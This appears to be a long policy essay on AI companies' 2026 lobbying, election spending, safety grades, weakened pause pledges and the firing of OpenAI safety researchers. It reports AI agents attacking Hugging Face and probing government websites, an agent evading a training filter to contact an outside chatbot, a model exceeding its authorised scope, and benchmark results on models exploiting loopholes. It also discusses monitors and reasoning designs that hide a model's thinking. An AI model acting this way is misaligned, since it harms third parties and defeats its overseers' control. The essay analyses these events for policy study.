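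Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED. American Mission and a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent the most, $4.8 million, on the race of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent over $500,000 each on Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, who lost too.

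These defeats don't show that the money failed to win votes or that it drove voters away. Democrats won across the country, including in states that had long been safely Republican. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost, which suggests that party mattered more than which AI network supported a candidate. Graham might have lost by more without the advertisements, or she may have received late support because she was already struggling.

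Donors also do not always get what they want from a winning candidate. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship after endorsing state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

### The price of public attention

Fairshake succeeded in 2024 with an issue that few voters followed closely. In exit polls in November 2026, however, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. This attention was recent, since AI had ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a voter survey that Rogelberg reported in June. It also came partly from anger about data centres and jobs, which frontier bills don't address.

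Some of the industry's behaviour fits Baron's prediction that public attention makes political influence more expensive. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had noticed the backlash. Leading the Future had spent just $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, and had $34 million in the bank when it last reported. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

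However, the groups may have held back for other reasons. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays TechCrunch, reports that Leading the Future considered money more effective in primaries, where candidates are less well known. Public First also spent little directly on the general election, although its position was popular. Its super PACs started July with only about $2 million between them, so it may have had less cash available. Election spending also cannot show whether companies shifted back towards self-regulation, which Baron's model also predicts.

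Anthropic said it was donating partly to "raise the salience" of the debate over AI policy, as activists do in Baron's model. But Leading the Future also drew some attention to the debate by spending $8 million on one primary. Bores said afterwards that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

The resistance may continue even if it becomes more expensive, because blocking a federal law takes fewer allies than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The group has said it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

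## Whether AI developers' safety work fell while they fought regulation

The substitution claim, applied to AI, is that developers did less safety work because they were fighting regulation. Federal filings show their lobbying spending, but no filing shows how much they spent on safety, so outsiders have to judge safety effort from published policies, outside tests, delayed releases and independent ratings.

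### Lobbying totals and safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on public evidence and their survey answers. The institute, a think tank concerned with AI risk, published the first edition in 2024. The table lists the index's grades alongside federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars.

| Company | Lobbying, 2024 | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying, January–September 2026 | Grade, 2024 | Grade, July 2026 |
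|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 | D+ or lower | C |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 3.1 | 5.6 | C | C+ |
| Google | 15 | 16.6 | 9.4 (to June) | D+ or lower | C |
| Meta | 24 | 26.3 | 19 | F | Above F, fourth of nine |
| xAI (lobbying by X) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 (to June) | D+ or lower | F |

Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* reports the 2025 totals, except for Anthropic's, which comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The 2024 figures were calculated from the growth rates in those sources. For 2026, the table adds up quarterly and half-year figures from Tech Oversight, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones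 en lobby en Washington* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The 2024 grades come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

Two rows in the table need careful reading. Issue One gives a figure for X, Elon Musk's social network, but not for xAI. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the 2025 lobbying spending of Google's parent, Alphabet, at only $13.1 million, perhaps because it leaves out subsidiaries' filings.

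The grades don't fit the substitution claim. OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied far more in 2026 than in 2024, and both got better grades. Meta's grade also improved, while its lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 was about 4% lower than a year earlier, judging by the fourth-quarter figure in Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between December 2025 and July 2026, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. X's lobbying was small throughout, so it can hardly have used up money that xAI would otherwise have spent on safety.

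This comparison is weak evidence because the index has changed. The first edition covered six companies and the latest covers nine, and a higher grade may partly reflect different questions or reviewers. Reviewers also seem to take politics into account. The 2026 edition faults the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI because their reassuring public statements don't match their companies' "commercial conduct and legislative stance". If reviewers mark companies down for opposing a bill, companies that resist regulation will get lower grades even where their safety work hasn't changed. That bias would make the grades more likely to support the substitution claim, but they still don't support it.

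Tests of finished models avoid this problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results that the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. One test measured how often a model exploited a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it read, with Anthropic's models close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose lobbying grew fastest, did well on the first test, and Anthropic also did well on the second. The tracker is too new to show whether any company has improved.

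### What the lobbying was for

Lobbying totals are also a poor measure of resistance, as the climate data showed. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on, and Anthropic has supported stricter safety rules. In the third quarter OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which could help companies warn one another about dangerous models. It also lobbied on copyright, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Meta has much larger legal problems outside frontier AI, including a settlement over teenagers' mental health that could cost it $18.6 billion.

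Anthropic's spending contradicts the claim that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation, which Infobae attributes to Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute gives an account that fits the evidence better. PYMNTS reports that she told the Financial Times the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry.

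Federal filings also leave out most of the fight over frontier AI bills, because it took place in state capitals. A company could have lobbied hard against SB 1047 in Sacramento without increasing the lobbying total in its federal filings.

### Weaker promises in fuller documents

The best evidence that developers substituted lobbying for safety work is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop development unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits. A pledge to pause is one of the few voluntary commitments that could cost a developer serious money. Over much the same period, three of the four companies increased their lobbying.

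However, five US developers, including xAI, expanded their published frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, according to the index. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. Some frameworks still lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

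SB 53 may have encouraged both changes, because it made frameworks compulsory and made firm promises legally riskier than vague ones. This is an inference from the law's incentives. Some of the companies' revised policies make a pause depend on what competitors do, which suggests that competition led to the changes instead.

Anthropic's case is the hardest to fit into the substitution claim. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped its unilateral pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. That same month, it announced its first $20 million for Public First Action, which supports regulation that would also bind Anthropic's rivals. There are at least two possible explanations, and neither involves fighting a bill. Anthropic may have sincerely feared losing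 ground by pausing alone, or it may have wanted to protect its reputation while dropping an expensive promise.

A weak threat of regulation could also have contributed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement for it. In December 2025, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had already blamed the poor grades on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). On this view, companies retreated because they expected too little regulation from Congress, much as Exxon cut climate research when it saw no near-term threat of legislation.

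### Who stopped the models in 2026

Some delays in 2026 were involuntary. In June the Trump administration made Anthropic restrict access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restrictions. Kommersant reported that the White House also asked OpenAI to postpone GPT-5.6. Counting these delays as safety effort would credit the companies for the government's decisions. The intervention also gave the companies a new subject to lobby on, since PYMNTS lists federal rules on releasing models among their main concerns.

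OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own systems, starting with its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its next models. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. OpenAI said that on September 20 another agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. It then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

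The threat of regulation was rising too. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. OpenAI halted the kinds of work in which its agents had misbehaved. Fear of new rules may have made the company more cautious, but it would have needed to halt that work even if no bill existed.

It's hard to say how much OpenAI lost by pausing. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a week after it restarted its largest run, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. That could mean that engineers fixed the fault quickly, or that the company lost little by waiting. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October, as Zvi notes in *AI #190*, so its record that autumn is mixed.

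OpenAI spent a record $1.53 million on federal lobbying in the same quarter as the pauses. Its safety effort and its lobbying rose together, which counts against substitution. This is weak evidence for the complements claim, because the July attack could have caused both increases by forcing OpenAI to tighten its controls and answer questions in Washington. Not all of the lobbying was resistance to regulation. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. The attack can explain only part of that position, because OpenAI's June 3 policy agenda had already asked Congress to require government evaluations of the most capable models.

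Competition for public trust may have led to another commitment. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI, and by November OpenAI had announced an arrangement that Zvi describes as "somewhat embedded". According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Amodei published a second essay in December, which lists five things he wants in AI legislation and the steps Anthropic has already taken towards them. Anthropic is using its voluntary measures to argue for a law rather than to forestall one.

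The White House accord of September 29 looks more like an attempt to forestall regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, board oversight and external audits, but the promise isn't legally enforceable. The accord would support the complements claim if the companies carried it out and their lobbyists then used it to argue against a law.

Planned share sales could have pushed the companies toward more safety work or less. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* connects the record lobbying with both companies' plans to go public and with the midterm elections. A company about to sell shares wants fast growth, so it has a reason not to delay a model, but it also has a lot to lose from an accident shortly before the sale. Anthropic went public in November, and its record so far doesn't show which motive was stronger.

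### A quarter of an hour's revenue

Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Zvi, so it took in as much as it spent on lobbying about every 17 minutes. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, the money Anthropic spent on federal lobbying from January to September would have paid for seven or eight researchers over those nine months.

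Meta's spending was just as lopsided, with $5.9 million for lobbying and $34.9 billion for capital projects in the third quarter, according to Meta (2026), or about $5,900 for every dollar of lobbying. Election spending is larger. Anthropic's two donations total $40 million, as does Meta's funding of its committees after refunds. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates. Even $40 million is too little to force either Anthropic or Meta to cut its safety budget.

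But resistance can replace safety effort without taking any money from it. The firm in the earlier worked example skips the voluntary programme because lobbying has already made the law unlikely, and a company with unlimited cash could make the same choice. Small lobbying budgets therefore rule out only the possibility that lobbying drew money away from safety work.

### Attention and credibility

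Companies can increase their lobbying budgets more easily than their executives' time. Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026 and Meta for 86, but each company has only one chief executive. Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, also sits on the White House's AI advisory council. The few people at the top of a company who usually decide whether to delay a valuable model also have to approve its position on a major bill. Technical staff can face a similar conflict. OpenAI lobbied on how to evaluate its models' hacking abilities, and officials would likely want to question the people who run those evaluations. Nobody has measured how much safety work these demands displace.

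Concern for credibility could make a company's resistance to regulation either support or undermine its safety effort. A company that opposes a bill because its own policy already covers the risk has a reason to keep that policy strong, since critics will notice if it weakens. But if outsiders come to see safety announcements as lobbying, they will discount all of them. An expensive safety measure will then earn the company less trust, and managers will have less reason to pay for it. The index already calls stated commitments an unreliable guide to what Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do.

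### The figure nobody publishes

None of the five companies regularly publishes safety spending figures that outsiders could compare. The most useful figure would be the computing power each company has used for safety research in each quarter since 2023, both as an amount and as a share of all its research computing. The amount matters because these companies are growing so fast. If safety research went from 10 units of computing out of 100 to 20 out of 300, its share would fall by a third even though the amount had doubled. Staff numbers would help check the result.

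The companies would also need to agree on what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and easier to sell, so a broad definition could include ordinary product development. An outside auditor would have to apply the same definition to every company.

Those figures would show whether safety effort fell. Researchers would also need to compare developers above and below a bill's size threshold to find out whether political resistance caused any fall. The next two years could be a good time to test this. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the November elections made major federal action on AI more likely. Developers that started publishing their figures now would have a record from before the new Congress votes on anything.

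## What happened to safety advocates inside AI companies

In August 2024, two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a letter attacking the company's opposition to SB 1047. Windows Central's *Ex-OpenAI researchers claim Sam Altman's public support for AI regulation* quotes them as saying they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely. They accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, of calling for regulation but opposing it "when actual regulation is on the table", and they wanted California to act without waiting for Congress. OpenAI replied that it strongly disagreed with this "mischaracterization" of its position.

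Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and Kokotajlo in April, months before the company announced its opposition. This timing does not fit the closing-ranks claim that safety advocates lose their influence or their jobs because of a fight like this one. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures by people known for concern about safety. One was Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control far more capable future systems. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team was struggling to get computing power although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. OpenAI then closed the team and spread its work across other research groups.

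Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in spring 2024, while SB 1047 was before California's legislature, but neither gave the bill as a reason for leaving. Their departures followed the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, which had left some employees doubting how the company was run. Commercial pressure and the aftermath of that attempt explain the departures better than the threat of regulation does. The departures also provide a baseline for judging later events, because safety advocates at OpenAI were losing influence before the company publicly opposed the bill.

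Some current employees of AI companies also backed SB 1047 in public. Their cases are more useful for testing the closing-ranks claim than those of Saunders and Kokotajlo, because these employees still had jobs to lose. A proper test would compare their later careers with those of colleagues who kept quiet. Former employees could also lose money by speaking out. Kokotajlo reported giving up equity in OpenAI to be free to criticise it.

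### OpenAI staff and Leading the Future

By 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to the super PAC network Leading the Future. OpenAI employees criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

An employee told Transformer that staff had raised the matter with OpenAI's global affairs team and complained about some of the company's own policy positions. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC.

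OpenAI said in a June 1 statement that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations, and that no outside political group spoke for the company. It described the Brockmans' support as personal and said all employees were free to donate to campaigns or advise them in a personal capacity. That rule covered Brockman's gift and also protected any employee who wanted to fund the other side.

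The statement reassured some staff. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment (getting models to follow human intentions), welcomed it and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was glad to have something to show congressional aides. Jain's remark suggests that the donation had made people in Washington less likely to believe OpenAI's technical staff.

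Ten days later, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million. The public heard about the change only on September 30, when the New York Times reported it.

People disagree about how much the staff had to do with it. Lovely (2026) credits employees in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, which draws on internal Slack messages. Guardrails Alliance, the rival super PAC backed by technology workers, credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Brockman's message is the most direct evidence that the staff's reaction mattered, though anyone writing to unhappy colleagues is likely to stress their feelings.

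Brockman may have had other reasons for cancelling the payment. In February Leading the Future had told the Times that it expected the second $25 million in the first quarter, so the money was already late when staff confronted Lehane in May. In an interview that month Brockman said that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Staff pressure probably contributed to the cancellation, but he might have cancelled the payment anyway.

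In July, some of OpenAI's staff also promised over $200,000 in total to Guardrails Alliance, which is on the other side, according to a Quartz report that Stan cites. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans held back. If staff pressure did stop the Brockmans' second gift, it shifted the balance of election money far more than the staff's own donations could.

Staff may also have influenced OpenAI's position on state law. They had told the company they were disappointed by its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI withdrew that support and endorsed the much stricter SB 315. Transformer reports this sequence without claiming that staff caused the change. SB 315 also suited OpenAI's strategy of using similar state laws as a model for Congress.

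This dispute is evidence against the claim that AI companies close ranks under the threat of regulation. After state AI laws prompted industry figures to set up the super PAC Leading the Future, OpenAI's staff objected more openly, one of them under his own name. They seem to have gained influence by doing so, but the company only had to publish a statement, and Brockman left his $25 million in the super PAC. The staff also had no control over what the super PAC did. Days after OpenAI condemned "astroturfing" (faking grassroots support) in its statement, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

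### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before the July attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by House Democrats that cites the New York Times. If the account is accurate, the executives gave a commercial reason, not a legal one, for overruling the two employees.

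The employees had a point. In October OpenAI said that when it replayed the July attack, its new monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach, which would have been plenty of time to switch the agents off. An earlier version might have done worse, because engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what to look for.

In early July, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving, and the safety teams moved under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. Chen said the reorganization would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions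 about models. It could do that, but it also made them answer to an executive responsible for research progress as well as safety. Chen's reasons again concern the pace of the business, and OpenAI announced the reorganization before it knew that its agents had attacked anyone.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July, after the attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to slow the development of the most advanced models so that safety research could keep up. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who coined the term "pacing", put the total at 1,386, including herself, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. OpenAI employees supplied 394 of the signatures.

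In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman then endorsed the idea of pacing, though they did not necessarily accept everything in the letter. A company can agree that the industry should slow down and still oppose a particular law requiring it to.

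The threat of regulation rose that summer, and hundreds of employees at a single company responded by openly petitioning for more government action. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff generally united behind their companies against regulation. The most likely reason for the petition is OpenAI's own security failure, which gave worried staff a concrete example and made their managers' reassurances less convincing. The advocates gained influence over what their leaders said in public. Their influence over what the companies did is less clear, since OpenAI's pauses in training followed its own agents' misbehaviour and might have happened without a petition.

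### The October dismissals

Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on keeping models "monitorable". Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper urging companies to preserve this ability. According to Wall Street Journal reporting carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, they and others became worried in the summer of 2026 about new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down.

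Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI Slack channel. By August he had helped write a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

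Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack with Greenblatt's help. He talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak thought METR was getting too little access, while Glaese wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property.

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks the company opened a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt, whom the staff suspected of passing information to the press. A week later OpenAI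 called all three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an October letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source of the leak and say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They say they talked to outsiders only as their jobs required, while OpenAI was still working out its rules for such investigations. Greenblatt also denies leaking anything. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he believed the real reason was his months of warnings about monitorability.

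OpenAI denies this. In an October 9 statement reprinted by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the "significant breach of trust" went beyond what the letter described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the researchers that the whole industry needed to commit to keeping models monitorable. OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

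Wang's case is the most confusing. She said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. In their letter, the researchers also mention rumours about a shared "board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never raised with them. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention a memo, so outsiders can't tell whether this was the further breach of trust the company meant.

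### Secrecy, advocacy or politics

The best-documented reason for OpenAI's leak inquiry is that the company wanted to protect its model designs. The inquiry began soon after a damaging article about those designs and focused on the person investigators suspected. Other developers also protect their designs. When Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" that autumn, it told its own employees not to discuss model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks.

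OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024. Both had worked on Leike's team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what information OpenAI thought they had leaked. The earlier firings make it less likely that the politics of 2026 explain the later dismissals, though they are also consistent with OpenAI using leak inquiries to get rid of troublesome researchers.

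A real leak inquiry could still have served as a pretext. OpenAI gave the researchers no written reasons, and what it told Wang doesn't match what its spokeswoman said later. But the company had tolerated a lot of criticism from the same people. Korbak had written on Twitter that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but glad he was allowed to say so. Balesni had said publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. OpenAI had also chosen Korbak to work with METR.

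It would help to know how OpenAI treated employees who had used similar channels but weren't critics. Korbak says disappearing messages are basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and OpenAI says using Signal was only part of the reason for the dismissals. Its security staff also questioned other employees. The researchers' explanation would be much more convincing if engineers with no record of dissent had kept the same kind of chats and kept their jobs, while OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if it had fired such engineers for the same conduct.

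The timing of the dismissals fits a political motive. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI dismissed two people who had helped investigate the attack just as the state began demanding documents about it and while Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act.

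But OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules, and Altman had endorsed the "pacing" that Wang campaigned for, so the company wasn't fighting all regulation that month. No public record shows a manager citing a bill as a reason for the dismissals. An investigation under existing law is also more like the lawsuits that worried the tobacco companies than like a proposed rule. A company under investigation may want tighter control over what its staff write to outsiders, but nothing public shows that this was OpenAI's reason.

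If OpenAI did hope to reduce its political exposure, the dismissals had the opposite effect. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who contrasted Altman's talk of slowing down with his company's treatment of "the very people hired to keep us safe". On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions, including some about what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed others after they raised concerns.

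### Access for outside evaluators

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR or restrict its access. On November 16 OpenAI instead announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its work from inside the company. But thezvi judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised on September 12, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms unacceptable.

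Some of the terms directly affect employees who want to raise a concern. Apollo Research, another of the four organisations, has said that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, as saying that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all and that none could read OpenAI's Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

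An employee can therefore reach some of the assessors, but may not be able to without managers finding out, which could be enough to keep people quiet after the dismissals. Korbak said former colleagues had told the three that they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but it is plausible because OpenAI hasn't explained what the three did wrong in enough detail for others to know what to avoid.

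Apollo won some protections. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply for being unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI probably wouldn't have agreed to that if it only wanted to hide its problems.

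Safety work as a whole did not obviously decline at OpenAI that autumn. Brockman said in November that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. But engineers who secure systems aren't necessarily safety advocates and may never argue for delaying a model. OpenAI could have increased its safety effort while losing three of the employees most likely to tell the company that the effort was inadequate.

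### What leaks and resignations leave out

Almost everything the public knows about these disputes comes from people who resigned, lost their jobs or spoke to reporters. An advocate who persuades a manager to delay a release has little reason to resign or speak to reporters. Suppose advocates win 70 of 100 arguments inside a company, but reporters hear about only two of the wins and ten of the losses. Readers would conclude that advocates nearly always lose.

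Public disputes can mislead about how a company treats safety advocates, because people who are afraid to object leave no record. A dispute that reaches the press may come from a company where staff feel safe enough to argue. OpenAI's employees have fought with their managers far more visibly than employees at Meta, Google or xAI, which may mean that OpenAI treats advocates worse or that it tolerates more dissent.

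Published accounts of a dismissal are often one-sided. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, while the people it fired could explain themselves at length. Both sides had a reason to present their own conduct favourably.

Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* criticises a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly promoting. Under the draft, the government could halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary persuaded a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk, and the order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also have barred states from requiring published safety plans. The draft suggests that a company known for supporting regulation also wanted to limit it, but it doesn't show whether anyone on Anthropic's staff had argued for a stronger version.

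### How much bargaining power researchers have

Wiblin argues that objections from staff work partly because AI companies fear losing people they need. Cigarette makers shared a position on health research, so a chemist who lost an argument about it at one company had little hope of winning it at another. AI researchers have more choice of employer. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the British government's AI safety institute, and Balesni helped found Apollo Research. Lilian Weng, who ran OpenAI's safety systems before Heidecke, left to co-found a competitor.

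In November 2023, about 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Several prominent safety researchers, including Leike and Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed. The threat helped Altman, whom some safety-minded colleagues distrusted. Scarce skills give this kind of power to researchers in general, so safety advocates benefit from it only when enough of their colleagues agree with them.

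Staff may also have had more success over Leading the Future than over monitorability partly because more of them objected. Many employees disliked the super PAC, and OpenAI could replace three researchers much more easily than the 394 employees who signed the petition. OpenAI also gave up almost nothing by meeting the petitioners' demands. If it ruled out a more powerful kind of model, it could lose its lead over competitors unless they agreed to the same limit.

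Researchers' ability to change employers gives them bargaining power, but it also makes companies more anxious about secrets. A researcher who knows how the next model works can take that knowledge to a competitor, so managers have a commercial reason to watch the people who talk most to outsiders. At AI companies, these are often safety staff, because checking a model's safety increasingly involves independent evaluators. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for talking to outsiders. Such rules would protect advocates from punishment for doing their jobs and make it easier to tell a real breach from a pretext.
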